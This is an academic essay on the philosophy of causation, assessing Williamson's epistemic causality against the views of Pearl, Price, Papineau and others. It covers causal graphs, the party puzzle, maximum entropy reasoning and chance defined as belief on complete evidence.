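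We can recognise a causal belief by the predictions, explanations and interventions it leads to. Pearl's example of mud and rain shows how it differs from a degree of belief. Someone who sees mud should become more confident that it has rained, because the two go together. But she won't explain the rain by the mud, and she won't try to end a drought by hosing her garden into mud. A person who thought that mud causes rain could have the same degrees of belief about when the two occur together, but would try to end the drought this way.

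On this theory, the doctor who blamed bad air reasoned correctly from her evidence. She was still wrong about the cause, because Williamson identifies the causal facts with what the best methods would establish from complete evidence, and she had only a small part of it. An ideal reasoner can be wrong in the same way even if she knows her own probabilities, since probabilities are only one of several indicators of causes, along with mechanisms, the order of events and the results of experiments.

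This removes the puzzle, but someone who thinks that causal relations exist in the world can agree that we have causal beliefs, that they are useful and that evidence supports some of them better than others. To persuade this person, Williamson needs to show that theories that place causal relations in the world do not work.

### Counterexamples to other theories

Most of these theories define a cause as something that either makes a difference to its effect or is connected to it by a mechanism. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, describes a case that is difficult for the difference-making theories. Jane Doe smoked and also breathed in asbestos. Her smoking gave her lung cancer, but the asbestos would have done so if the smoking had not. She would still have had cancer without the smoking, so the smoking made no difference to whether she got it, even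 though it was the cause.

A defender can reply that the smoking would have made a difference if there had been no asbestos. Shan and colleagues answer that this fails when exactly one of a set of causes must always be present. Suppose a switch has three positions, each of which sends current through a different wire to the same bell. When the switch is in the second position, the second wire's current makes the bell ring, but no position lets us see what happens without any current. A defender could still imagine cutting the other two wires. The case therefore refutes simple difference-making theories, but it may not refute more careful ones.

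Germund Hesslow published another example in 1976, about contraceptive pills. The pill can cause blood clots, but so can pregnancy, which the pill prevents. Suppose that four in ten women who don't take the pill become pregnant, and that no woman who takes it does.

| | Clots per 10,000 women without the pill | Clots per 10,000 women on the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Not pregnant | 1 | 5 |
| Pregnant | 11 | No cases |
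| All women | 5 | 5 |

Overall, clots are equally common in the two groups, even though the pill causes them. A theory that identifies causes with overall correlations gets this case wrong. A theory that also looks at women who are not pregnant can get it right, but must explain why that is the right comparison without relying on knowledge of causes.

Mechanism theories easily account for Jane's case, since a biological process led from her smoking to her cancer. They struggle to account for absences. A lack of vitamin C causes scurvy, but a lack is not an object or an activity, so it cannot be part of a mechanism. Difference-making theories easily account for scurvy, because people who get enough vitamin C don't develop it.

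Since each type of theory succeeds where the other fails, Ned Hall proposed in 2004 that there are two concepts of cause and that satisfying either is enough. De Vreese (2006), in *Pluralism in the Philosophy of Causation*, reports that Francis Longworth found counterexamples to this proposal too. They combine the two difficulties. For example, suppose a reactor gets coolant only if two technicians both press a button. Neither does, and the reactor overheats. It would still have overheated if just one had pressed.

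| Cause and effect | Does the cause make a difference? | Does a mechanism connect them? |
|---|---|---|
| Jane's smoking and her cancer | No | Yes |
| Lack of vitamin C and scurvy | Yes | No |
| One technician's failure to press and the overheating | No | No |

It would be strange to say that neither technician's failure had anything to do with the overheating. But someone who holds Hall's view could say that only the two failures together were a cause, and that we single out each technician because each is to blame. Longworth himself considered whether appealing to responsibility could save Hall's view.

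Shan and colleagues also object that we don't use the word "cause" as if it had two meanings. If a doctor says that a patient's probability of survival is 70%, the patient can sensibly ask whether this is a survival rate or the doctor's own confidence. If the doctor says that a disease shortens life, nobody asks which kind of causing the doctor means.

Epistemic causality avoids all these counterexamples because it does not define causes in terms of difference-making or mechanisms. Shan and colleagues also doubt that anyone could produce a conclusive counterexample. If some consideration settled that the technician's failure was a cause, the best methods of causal inquiry would include that consideration, so the failure would also count as a cause under the theory.

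This immunity is less of an advantage than it seems. If a theory's verdict is whatever turns out to be correct, the fact that it matches our verdicts doesn't support it. Such a theory also doesn't help us decide whether the technician's failure was a cause, whereas Hall's view gives a definite answer that we can criticise.

Shan and colleagues' second argument is that everyone needs causal beliefs and methods for forming them, so if these are enough to explain causal claims, parsimony gives us no reason to add causal relations in the world. They recognise that a similar argument might seem to lead to an epistemic theory of tables and chairs, and reply that the ordinary theory of furniture is simpler and faces no counterexamples. The reply is sensible, but it makes the argument from parsimony depend on the failure of the other theories of causality.

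### Evidence of association and of mechanism

A third argument starts from how scientists establish causal claims. In 2007 Federica Russo and Williamson proposed that one normally needs to establish two things to show that A causes B. The first is that A and B are correlated even after controlling for B's other known causes. The second is that some mechanism connects A to B and can explain the difference A makes.

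Research on social status and health illustrates the thesis. People of lower socioeconomic status have shorter lives, and low status is associated with all 14 major causes of death in an international classification of diseases. Sceptics replied that status might only accompany the real causes. The sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan therefore looked for mechanisms and, with their colleagues, found many. For example, poorer people are more likely to smoke and to have jobs that combine high demands with little control, which are associated with heart disease. Richer people have more money, knowledge and useful contacts to protect their health. No single mechanism explains most of the association, and the mechanisms' relative importance changes over time, but Link and Phelan concluded that status is a "fundamental cause" of disease.

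Williamson mentions homeopathy as a case that fails the second requirement. Even if some studies found that patients who took homeopathic remedies recovered more often, most scientists would not accept that the remedies work, because they know of no plausible mechanism. Conversely, knowing how a drug acts on a disease is not enough if trials show that patients who take it do no better.

Russo and Williamson think this counts against the rival theories. If causes were just difference-makers, the right sort of association should be enough to establish a causal claim, and if causes were just things connected to their effects by mechanisms, a mechanism should be enough. Epistemic causality allows both to be evidence without identifying causality with either.

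One objection is that researchers sometimes seem to establish causal claims from association alone. Papineau thinks that correlations, together with general principles linking correlations to causes, satisfactorily established that smoking causes lung cancer. A defender of the thesis could reply that people already had some idea of how inhaled smoke might damage the lungs. The word "normally" in the thesis also allows for exceptions, but the more exceptions there are, the less the thesis can show about what causality is.

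Randomised trials raise a related problem. If researchers assign a drug at random, differences between the patients are unlikely to explain why those who got it did better. Shan and colleagues accept that a high-quality trial can therefore indirectly confirm that a mechanism exists, even if nobody knows what it is. So a good enough trial could meet both requirements on its own. Saying that a mechanism exists would then mean little more than saying that the correlation is not misleading, which difference-making theorists also want to establish.

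The inference from evidence to the nature of causality is weaker still. A jeweller may need two tests to establish that a ring is gold, although gold is only one thing. Similarly, a difference-making theorist can say that a correlation is the right sort only if no hidden common cause explains it. For example, anxiety and high blood pressure might be correlated only because social class affects both. Since researchers can rarely measure every possible common cause, a known mechanism is valuable evidence that the correlation is the right sort. Shan and colleagues mention Erik Weber's attempt to reconcile a probabilistic theory with the thesis, but maintain that nobody has adequately met the challenge. The reply about hidden common causes seems to meet most of it.

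### Pearl's causal assumptions

Pearl agrees with Williamson that probabilities do not determine causes. *Beyond Bayes* (2010), a blog post, quotes Pearl's essay on why he is only half a Bayesian. He became a Bayesian in 1971 after reading Savage, who convinced him that it is silly to ignore what we know, that probability is the natural language for expressing it, and that more observations will eventually correct mistaken priors. Thirty years later he still accepted the first claim, but he doubted the second and thought the third was false in general. He had come to believe that most human knowledge is about causes, and that the language of probability cannot express even the simple fact that "mud does not cause rain".

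A Bayesian can express this by giving "mud causes rain" a very low probability, as one reader of the post objected, but that doesn't explain what "causes" means, which is Pearl's point.

It is easy to see why probabilities alone fall short. Suppose A and C are correlated, but become independent once we fix the value of B. This pattern fits at least three causal graphs:

- A → B → C
- A ← B ← C
- A ← B → C

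Changing A could change C only if the first graph is right. Papineau points out that correlations with other quantities could settle which graph is right, but only given general principles about how causes and correlations are related, and those principles are themselves causal assumptions. A participant in the LessWrong discussion quotes Pearl as writing that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption" that observation without experiments cannot test.

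Two researchers with the same observations but different causal assumptions can reach different conclusions, and the observations don't show who is right. This is a difficulty for the objective part of epistemic causality. Williamson can count the assumptions as part of each researcher's evidence, but then his theory doesn't require the researchers to agree. Experiments can sometimes settle the matter. When they can't, he has to say which causal assumptions people are entitled to start from.

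Pearl also seems to treat causal assumptions as claims about how the world would respond to interventions, not just about how we should think. Shan and colleagues could adopt his methods for working out the effects of interventions without accepting this view.

### Causes from an agent's point of view

Huw Price, like Williamson, connects causality with the people who make causal claims, but he thinks the connection depends on their being agents. In a 1993 paper, he and Peter Menzies explained causation through the probabilities that an agent should use when deciding what to do. Price's *The practical arrow* gives an example of how these can differ from an observer's probabilities. Suppose people who grew up in Berlin tend to choose a particular kind of doughnut. An observer who sees a woman choose one should become more confident that she grew up there. But it would be absurd for her to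 choose it in order to have grown up in Berlin, even if she has forgotten where she grew up. When choosing, she should treat the past as independent of her choice.

Price also imagines angels who watch people and predict what they will do, but never act and have no preferences about the world. He argues that such observers would lack our sense of being able to control the future, even if they could observe themselves. Michael Dummett, whom Price discusses, thought intelligent trees able to watch but not act might still have a thinner concept of cause, based on explanation. Shan and colleagues could agree with Dummett, because they count explanation and prediction among the uses of causal beliefs.

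Price could complain that epistemic causality lists three uses without explaining what connects them. It also treats the order of events as an indicator of causes without explaining why causes come before their effects. In *Causal Perspectivalism*, Price (2005) argues that a deliberating agent's viewpoint explains this direction better than rival accounts do. His comparison of causation with chance is similar to Williamson's. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) proposes that part of what makes something causation is that beliefs about it guide what an agent expects from her possible actions, much as Lewis held that chance is by definition something that guides degrees of belief.

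If causes depend on an agent's viewpoint, creatures in a very different situation might correctly apply causal words to different things, and there would be no fully objective answer to what causes what. *Causal Projectivism, Agency, and Objectivity* (Popa 2016) argues that this relativity is harmless because deliberation has the same structure for every agent. DeWitt thinks that one can explain causal concepts by their practical use and still hold that causation itself does not depend on anyone's perspective.

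Papineau objects that we have to know about causes before we can choose rationally. Suppose rich parents more often choose expensive schools, and their children also do better in exams because of their home life. The correlation between choosing such a school and getting good results then exaggerates what the school contributes. A parent needs causal knowledge to separate the school's influence from that of the family's wealth. Epistemic causality faces a milder version of this objection. The theory describes which interventions a causal belief should lead us to make, but it's natural to ask what feature of the world makes some of them succeed.

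Wolfgang Spohn comes closer to accepting the conclusion of the puzzle. Papineau lists him among the philosophers who reduce causal order to patterns of probability, and Spohn takes these to be patterns in a person's beliefs. Roughly, A is a direct cause of B for someone if A comes before B and, given everything else that happened before B, makes B more credible to that person. Causes are then relative to a person's beliefs. Spohn treats it as a substantial further question when such relative claims can be objectively true.

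His doubts challenge Williamson because how much one event supports another depends on how fast a person learns from experience, and Carnap could not settle that rate by logic alone. If causal beliefs depend on that rate too, two people with the same evidence could disagree about causes without either being irrational. Williamson needs a norm that rules out such disagreement, and he can't assume that the norms for degrees of belief will provide it.

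### Causal claims and their consequences

Julian Reiss's view, inferentialism, is that the meaning of a causal claim consists in what people infer it from and what they infer from it. Williamson's epistemic causality is similar, but it characterises causal beliefs only by the inferences people draw from them, not by the evidence for them.

He has two reasons for leaving out the evidence. Researchers can run randomised trials of tobacco smoke on mice but, for ethical reasons, not on people. On Reiss's view, "causes" would therefore mean different things in "smoke causes cancer in mice" and "smoke causes cancer in humans". Reiss's view also makes it hard to see how scientists could improve their methods, because if a new method changes the meaning of a causal claim, it can't be a better way to establish the original claim.

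These are good reasons, but Reiss can reply that what follows from causal claims varies too. Clark Glymour, whom De Vreese quotes, gives the example of a woman's sex or race causing other people to treat her in a certain way. He used it against James Woodward's theory, which explains causation in terms of possible interventions, because it is hard to say what intervening on someone's race would be. The claim still helps us predict and explain how people treat her, but it doesn't give us a reason to change her race. To control how people treat her, we should change the people who discriminate.

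Shan and colleagues say their theory can allow such causes because it doesn't restrict what can be a cause. They still have to explain why a belief that supports predictions and explanations, but no intervention on the cause, is the same kind of belief as the belief that smoking causes cancer. Reiss would say it is not. Williamson can answer that causal beliefs typically have the uses he lists but need not have all of them, though this makes it less clear which beliefs count as causal.

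### Papineau's structures of laws

Papineau once thought that causes were nothing more than patterns of correlation, but cases like Hesslow's changed his mind. His 2025 theory is that X causes Y if X is an ancestor of Y in a certain structure of laws. The laws are deterministic, and each quantity depends on earlier ones in the structure and on a "noise" term that covers everything else. The noise terms have to be independent of one another. Suppose, for example, that weight and anxiety both affect blood pressure:

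weight = e₁

anxiety = e₂

blood pressure = weight + anxiety + e₃

Here e₁, e₂ and e₃ are independent, and each quantity has a suitable unit. With a little algebra, we can make blood pressure come first:

blood pressure = e₁ + e₂ + e₃

weight = blood pressure − (e₂ + e₃)

anxiety = blood pressure − (e₁ + e₃)

These equations are just as true, but their noise terms overlap. For instance, e₂ and e₃ each occur in the noise terms for both blood pressure and weight. Papineau concludes that only the first set gives the causal order. The direction of causation therefore comes from the independence of the noise terms, not from anyone's beliefs or a prior assumption about time.

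The test is not perfect. If weight alone affected blood pressure, and both quantities followed bell curves, we could write an equation in either direction with independent noise. Papineau grants that some structures with independent noise run against the causal order. He thinks stricter requirements can exclude them, but leaves most of the details to a forthcoming book.

Papineau's theory deals well with many of the earlier counterexamples. The pill causes clots because it is an ancestor of clots in the laws, even if its two effects cancel out. The theory can also handle absences, since a quantity can have the value "none". For Jane, we hold fixed that the later steps by which asbestos causes cancer did not occur, and ask whether she would have had cancer without smoking. She would not, so her smoking was the cause. The case of the technicians is harder, because if we hold fixed the second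 technician's failure, the first technician's failure has no effect. We would have to imagine that the second technician pressed the button. Papineau accepts that some cases need such treatment, but he does not settle when it is legitimate.

He also has to accept some surprising consequences. Quantum mechanics suggests that the laws are not deterministic, so he relies on everyday events behaving as if the laws were. And if causation depends on large-scale structure, as he believes, then in a world of only two particles, neither could cause the other to move, even if they collided.

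If Papineau's theory succeeds, it undermines much of the case for epistemic causality. The puzzle at the start disappears because his probabilities are physical, and an ideal reasoner can easily be wrong about them. The argument from failure loses its force, and so does the argument from parsimony, since Shan and colleagues defend epistemic theories only where simpler theories cannot succeed. They could still point out that Papineau leaves open how far the choice of quantities depends on our practical interests. Whatever causes turn out to be, a researcher who does not yet know the laws still has to decide which causal beliefs her evidence supports.

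## How evidence fixes causal beliefs, and how these change probabilities

Williamson represents causal beliefs with a causal graph, also called a directed acyclic graph. Each point is a variable, such as whether a patient takes a drug, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second. "Directly" is relative to the graph, which may leave out intermediate steps. The arrows must not form a loop, because then a variable would be among its own causes. Two variables allow three graphs (X → Y, Y → X, and no arrow), three variables allow 25, and four allow 543. Evidence has to narrow this choice if causal beliefs are to be objective.

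### One best graph

In 2005 Williamson wanted the evidence to select a single graph. Williamson (2006), in *Causal Pluralism versus Epistemic Causality*, sets out the procedure in a slightly revised form. Its main steps are:

1. The agent works out her degrees of belief by maximising entropy.
2. She rules out every graph that conflicts with what she knows about mechanisms, theory and the order of events.
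3. Unless step 2 forbids it, she draws an arrow from A to B whenever her degrees of belief make them dependent given A's direct causes and B's other direct causes.
4. She draws no other arrows.

Holding A's causes fixed in step 3 imitates an intervention on A, because it removes any correlation that comes only from a shared cause. Suppose an agent considers air pressure, a barometer reading and a storm. She knows that barometers don't affect the pressure and that the storm comes last, so the only possible arrows are from pressure to reading, from pressure to storm and from reading to storm. The reading and the storm are correlated, but once she knows the pressure, the reading gives her no further information about the storm. She therefore draws only the first two arrows, and doesn't expect that holding the barometer's needle still would prevent a storm.

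Often several graphs imply the same independencies, as a chain and a fork can, and the agent must choose one. Williamson cites a study suggesting that such a group contains four graphs on average, which leaves the agent free to choose the directions of about two arrows. He concludes that the evidence determines causal beliefs to a very high degree. This understates the agent's freedom, because the direction of an arrow may matter most. If insomnia and depression occur together and nobody knows which comes first, one doctor may believe that insomnia causes depression and another the reverse. Degrees of belief in snow of 0.21 and 0.29 are at least close, but these doctors would recommend different treatments.

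The 2006 revision also has an odd consequence. Suppose two symptoms tend to occur together, the agent knows that neither causes the other, and blood type is the only other variable she considers. Under the 2005 rule she would choose the graph with no arrows. The revised rule first minimises the number of unexplained dependencies, so she comes to believe that blood type causes both symptoms. She believes this only because she considers no other variable, even though her own degrees of belief treat blood type as unrelated to either symptom. Williamson answers that better evidence may reveal the missing correlations, but it may also show that there are none. It would be more sensible to conclude that the symptoms have some unknown common cause.

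A more basic problem is that a single graph can't express suspended judgement. If the agent has no evidence about X and Y, maximising entropy makes them independent, and she adopts the graph with no arrow between them. But a missing arrow means that neither causes the other, so her lack of evidence leads her to deny a causal connection. Someone with no evidence about whether it will snow can adopt a degree of belief of 0.5, but a graph must either include an arrow or omit it.

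### A set of graphs

For this reason, Williamson now represents causal beliefs by a set of graphs. He calls this imprecise causal belief, and he calls the older version precise. The agent believes that X causes Y if every graph in her set has an arrow from X to Y, denies it if none does, and otherwise suspends judgement.

Williamson's norm of Causal Calibration, which he modelled on Chance Calibration, links the agent's belief set to evidence. If the evidence implies that the correct causal graph lies in a certain set, every graph in the agent's belief set should lie in the convex hull of that set. Since we can't average arrows as we average probabilities, Williamson redefines "convex hull". A graph belongs to the hull if it has every arrow that all members of the set have, and no arrow that all of them lack.

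Suppose trials and laboratory work leave two possibilities for a drug (X), lower blood pressure (Y) and relief from headaches (Z). Either the drug lowers blood pressure and this relieves headaches (X → Y and Y → Z), or the drug does the two things separately (X → Y and X → Z). The arrow X → Y is in both graphs, so the evidence establishes it. The arrows Y → X, Z → X and Z → Y are in neither, so the evidence rules them out. The arrows Y → Z and X → Z are in one graph each, so they remain open, and the hull contains four graphs, one for each way of including or leaving out these two arrows.

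| Graph | X → Y | Y → Z | X → Z | Left open by the evidence itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Causal Calibration alone lets the agent keep any one or more of these four graphs. The corresponding equivocation norm requires her to keep all four, so that she is committed only to what the evidence establishes or rules out. Williamson formulates this norm but takes no position on whether to adopt it.

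He seems to need the norm, because without it the agent could keep only graph 4 and firmly believe in both open arrows, although her evidence implies that exactly one of them is right. The mixtures that Chance Calibration allows are easier to defend, since a degree of belief of 0.48 is a sensible compromise between chances of 0.45 and 0.5, while graph 4 isn't a compromise between graphs 1 and 2.

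Keeping all four graphs also has a drawback. In graph 3 nothing relieves headaches, so the agent suspends judgement about whether the drug relieves them, even though her evidence shows that it does, in one way or another. Williamson leaves open whether to count indirect causes. If we do, the drug causes relief in both of the original graphs, and so it must do so in every graph in the hull. But the difficulty returns if a doctor knows that exactly one of two pills works. The hull then includes a graph in which neither works, so the doctor's causal beliefs no longer contain the useful fact that giving both pills would help. To use this fact, the doctor would have to consult the evidence, which still contains it.

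A set of graphs also doesn't show how strongly the evidence supports an open arrow. The four graphs stay the same whether the evidence favours Y → Z by a hundred to one or not at all, so the agent needs degrees of confidence as well. Shan and colleagues think an ideal theory of causal evidence should determine how confident to be in a claim that is neither established nor ruled out.

Causal Calibration also doesn't cover how the agent gets from her evidence to the first two graphs, which Williamson leaves to scientific method. He accepts that the result may depend on what is at stake, since an agent who has more to lose from excluding the true graph may want to exclude fewer graphs. Unlike degrees of belief, causal beliefs don't need a separate rule for deferring to experts about the past. A specialist's opinion that a virus caused last year's outbreak, for example, is ordinary evidence about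 what caused it.

### The party puzzle

Causal beliefs should in turn affect degrees of belief, and the maximum entropy principle can give wrong results without them. The best-known example is the party puzzle that Hunter presented in *Causality and maximum entropy updating* (1989), in which Clyde decides whether to go only after finding out what Al and Bill have decided.

We can work through a simpler version of the puzzle by counting. Suppose we know only that Clyde will stay at home if Al and Bill both go. This excludes one of the eight combinations of who goes. Al goes in three of the remaining seven, so if these are equally probable, his probability of going falls from 1/2 to 3/7. If we learn that Bill is going, it falls to 1/3. But Clyde's later reaction gives us no reason to think that Al is less likely to go, or that Al is avoiding Bill.

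In Hunter's version, we know Clyde's chance of going in each of the four possible cases. Let p_i be the probabilities of the four combinations of Al's and Bill's decisions, and h_i the entropy of Clyde's decision in each. The total entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log p_i + Σ p_i h_i.

The four chances fix every h_i, so only the p_i can vary. If we define

q_i = e^(h_i) / Σ e^(h_j),

then H equals log Σ e^(h_j) minus the cross-entropy distance from p to q. Entropy is therefore highest when this distance is 0, which means that each p_i equals q_i.

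| | Both go | Only Al | Only Bill | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clyde's chance of going | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Entropy of his decision, h | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| e^h | 1.38 | 2 | 2 | 1.65 |
| Probability of the combination | 0.197 | 0.284 | 0.284 | 0.235 |

Al's probability of going is therefore 0.197 + 0.284, or about 0.48, and his probability of going given that Bill goes is 0.197/0.481, or about 0.41. The quantity e^h is effectively a number of equally probable options. It is 2 when exactly one of the others goes, because Clyde's decision is then as uncertain as a coin toss, and only 1.38 when both go, because he will then almost certainly stay at home. Maximising entropy gives the most probability to the combinations of Al's and Bill's choices that leave Clyde's decision most uncertain.

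The same effect can occur without creating any false dependence. Lukasiewicz (2013), in *Credal Networks under Maximum Entropy*, discusses a man whose burglar alarm may prompt his daughter to phone him. He knows only that she will phone with probability u if she hears the alarm. Maximising entropy makes the probability that a burglary sets off the alarm

1/(1 + 2u^u(1 − u)^(1 − u)).

This is 0.5 if u is 0.5, but only 1/3 if the daughter is certain to phone. The alarm's reliability should not depend on the habits of someone who listens for it.

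### The Causal Irrelevance Principle

Williamson proposes the Causal Irrelevance Principle to take account of the knowledge that Clyde's decision is an effect of the other two. Under this principle, if an agent knows that a variable causes none of the others, her degrees of belief about the others should be the same as if that variable were not in her language, provided her numerical evidence allows this.

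He bases the principle on an asymmetry between causes and effects. If we learn that Al and Bill rely on the same train, we should treat their decisions as connected, because news that one of them is coming suggests that the train is running. If we learn only that their decisions will both influence Clyde, we have no reason to treat them as connected.

Clyde's decision doesn't cause Al's or Bill's, so the agent first sets it aside. She then has no evidence about Al and Bill, and maximising entropy gives each of their four combinations a probability of 1/4. These probabilities are compatible with Clyde's four chances, so she keeps them when she considers his decision again. Al's probability of going is 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 if she learns that Bill is going. She can still learn about causes from their effects. Clyde's overall probability of going is the average of his four chances, 0.475,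 and if she sees him at the party, her degree of belief that Al is there should fall to 0.15/0.475, or about 0.32.

The agent can use the principle without knowing the whole causal graph. In the drug example, relief from headaches causes nothing else in any of the four graphs, so her degrees of belief about the drug and blood pressure should be the same as if she had never considered headaches, even though she doesn't know what relieves them.

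Whether this is part of the maximum entropy method or a patch for it depends partly on what counts as evidence. Williamson can argue that an agent must turn her evidence into constraints before she maximises entropy, and that causal knowledge is evidence like any other. Hunter's solution supports this argument. Lukasiewicz explains that Hunter replaced the conditional probabilities with probabilities of counterfactuals, such as "if Al and Bill both went, Clyde would go", and proved that maximising entropy then creates no dependence between the causes.

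In a simplified version, Clyde has 16 possible policies, since he could go or stay in each of four situations. If we treat the numbers 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 as constraints on his policy, they don't constrain what Al and Bill will do, so maximising entropy leaves the probability that each of them goes at 1/2. This approach needs no extra principle, only a more accurate statement of what we know about Clyde.

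But Williamson's position looks less unified in the case of Judy Benjamin. When she received the message about the odds within the Red area, the same calculation that goes wrong for Al and Bill lowered her confidence that she was in that area, and Williamson defended that result. If she knew that she had landed in the Red or Blue area first and then wandered into a quadrant, his principle would keep her confidence at 0.5. He has to hold that the shift is a mistake when the agent knows the causal order and correct when she doesn't. Critics will think that the shift was wrong in both cases and that the error is just easier to see in the party case.

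The condition about numerical evidence causes another difficulty. Suppose the agent also knows Clyde's overall chance of going. If it is 0.475, the principle applies, and her degree of belief that Al goes, given that Bill does, is 0.5. If it is 0.48, equal probabilities for the four combinations no longer fit the evidence. Read literally, the principle then no longer applies, and ordinary entropy maximisation gives about 0.43. A change of 0.005 in Clyde's chance should not change her degree of belief about Al by 0.07. This jump also violates continuity, one of Paris and Vencovská's conditions on a rule of inference. The idea behind the principle seems to belong in the method, but this formulation of it looks ad hoc.

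### Maximising entropy in causal order

Later work builds causal order into the calculation itself. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (Janzing, 2021) starts with a device that has three entrances at the top and three exits at the bottom. A ball that enters at entrance 1 can leave by exit 2 or 3, while a ball that enters at entrance 2 or 3 can leave only by exit 1, so there are four possible paths.

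| Path between top and bottom | Ball enters from the top | Direction unknown | Ball enters from the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1, bottom 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Top 1, bottom 3 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Top 2, bottom 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Top 3, bottom 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

If we know the ball enters from the top, we should treat the three entrances as equally probable, then divide each entrance's probability equally among the exits it leads to. Giving every path a probability of 1/4 would make entrance 1 twice as probable as either of the others, as if leading to more exits made an entrance more likely.

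Janzing justifies the two stages by assuming that separate mechanisms produce the cause and determine how the effect depends on it. He admits that this is an assumption about the world, and it fails if someone secretly matches the mechanism to the cause. It also needn't apply if an informant who has seen the ball tells us that its path was one of the four, because the report describes a single outcome rather than how the device works. He sees nothing wrong with then giving each path a probability of 1/4. This distinction gives Williamson a better answer about Judy Benjamin, since what she should believe would depend on whether the message describes a mechanism or reports her own position.

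The same reasoning leads to a causal version of maximum entropy. Suppose a long series of cases fits the constraints, every possible series of causes is equally probable, and, given the causes, every possible series of effects is equally probable. Nearly all the probability then falls close to one distribution, which we can find by first maximising the entropy of the cause and then the average entropy of the effect given the cause. Sun and colleagues had proposed this rule in 2006, but according to Janzing they supported it only with intuitions about examples. In one example, ordinary entropy maximisation gives a continuous cause two separate peaks merely because it influences a yes-or-no outcome.

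In the party example, this rule agrees with the Causal Irrelevance Principle and removes the jump. If Clyde's overall chance of going is 0.48, we look for the highest-entropy distribution over Al's and Bill's decisions that is compatible with this figure. The probability that Al goes, given that Bill does, is then about 0.49 instead of 0.43.

The two versions of maximum entropy can give very different probabilities. In another example adapted from Janzing, ten people stand in line to pass on a message, and each person after the first can receive it only if the person before them did. There are eleven possible outcomes, from nobody receiving it to everybody receiving it. Ordinary entropy maximisation makes these outcomes equally probable, so the first person has a probability of 10/11 of receiving the message, just because there are ten people in the line. The causal version gives the first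 person a probability of 1/2 and halves it at each step, so the tenth has a probability of about 0.001.

Lukasiewicz proves that if each variable has at most one direct cause, maximising entropy over all the variables at once respects the independencies in the graph. If some variable has more than one direct cause, it may not. Maximising entropy one variable at a time, with causes before their effects, always respects these independencies, and it replaces one large calculation with many small ones.

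His result concerns evidence about how each variable depends on its direct causes. Janzing shows that other evidence can make the sequential method fail. Suppose two lamps have no causal connection, and we know only that they always show the same colour, red or green. Maximising entropy for the first lamp makes red and green equally probable. The graph then requires the second lamp's colour to be independent of the first's, but independent lamps can't always match if the first could be either colour. They can satisfy both conditions only if both are certainly red or both are certainly green, and the evidence favours neither.

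Williamson can avoid this impasse in the way he answered Wheeler about independent chances, by saying that the lamps' chances may be independent even if our beliefs about them are not. His calibration norm allows an even mixture of the two solutions, on which each lamp has a probability of 1/2 of being red and the two always match. This is the sensible thing to believe, but it means that variables with no causal connection can be dependent in the agent's beliefs, so she can't always use her causal graph to break the calculation into small parts.

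## Chance and causation as beliefs on complete evidence

Williamson says that two lamps' chances may be independent although our beliefs about them are not, and this relies on facts about chance that hold whatever anyone knows. There seem to be many such facts in physics. Half of any large quantity of cobalt-60 decays in about 5.27 years, so the chance that a particular atom decays within the next five years is about 0.48. An atom in a rock that nobody will ever examine has the same chance. It also seems to be a fact, and not just a well-supported opinion, that smoking causes cancer.

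People who interpret probabilities as degrees of belief can also accept physical chances. Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, called himself a subjectivist and thought that science needs both concepts. Williamson has explored the more ambitious view that facts about chances and causes are facts about what it would be rational to believe on complete evidence.

### The two definitions

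In 2005 Williamson called chance "ultimate belief", meaning the degree of belief that someone ought to have if she knew the entire history of the universe up to the time in question. His later version adds the ability to infer chances correctly from what she knows. The chance of A at a time is then x if and only if every rational agent who had this ability and knew all the particular facts up to that time would believe A to degree x.

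An example from Lewis shows why the definition mentions a time. Someone enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin to choose her way whenever the path divides. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% when she enters, 26% at 11:30 after some bad luck, and 78% at 11:45. If she arrives at 11:49, her chance is 100% from then on. An observer who saw every turn but couldn't foresee the tosses would change his degree of belief in the same way.

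The definition also explains why it is rational to defer to experts. A weather forecaster has more data than most of us and better ways of drawing conclusions from them, so her degree of belief in rain is likely to be closer to the ideal one.

For causation, the ideal evidence covers the future too. A causes B if and only if every rational agent who knew all particular facts at all times, and could infer causes correctly from them, would believe that A causes B. Shan and colleagues give a version in terms of causal epistemologies, which are theories about which causal claims are appropriate on given evidence. A causes B if the total evidence would establish this under every optimal causal epistemology, and A does not cause B if the total evidence would rule it out under every one. If the optimal epistemologies differ on this, there is no fact of the matter.

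| | Chance | Causation |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal evidence | All particular facts up to a time | All particular facts at all times |
| Can the answer change over time? | Yes | No |
| What if ideal agents still disagree? | The event has no definite chance | It is indeterminate whether A causes B |

### Circularity

Williamson points out that a degree of belief is not a belief about a chance. If it were, the definition of chance would be circular. Someone may also have a degree of belief that an atom's chance of decay is 0.48, but that is a further belief, which the definition does not use.

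A more serious worry concerns the calibration norm, which requires agents to fit their beliefs to chances. If chances are what an ideal agent believes, the norm seems to require her to believe whatever she believes. In 2005 Williamson answered that the norm can refer to indicators of chance, such as frequencies, symmetries and physical laws, instead of chances themselves. This works well for cobalt-60. The history of the universe contains a vast number of these atoms, and about 48% of those intact at the start of any five-year period decay by its end, so an agent can arrive at 0.48 without the concept of chance. But Williamson admitted that it is hard to state in general how these indicators constrain belief.

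Williamson later replied that the definition presupposes something about chance only in the step from evidence to chances, and that classical statistics describes this step without mentioning rational belief. This is true, but the statistical description uses other probabilities. To calculate a confidence interval, a statistician has to work out how probable various samples would be for each possible value of the chance. If these probabilities are chances, the definition is circular again. If they are frequencies, the definition relies on frequencies from the start, though Williamson could still say that it can assign a probability to a single atom, which a frequency can't.

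The definition of causation is also circular. Researchers who test whether a drug works try to rule out common causes of taking the drug and recovering, so their methods already use the concept of a cause. Perhaps the circularity is harmless if the aim is to explain what we use causal claims for, but then someone who doesn't already know what a cause is can't learn it from the definition.

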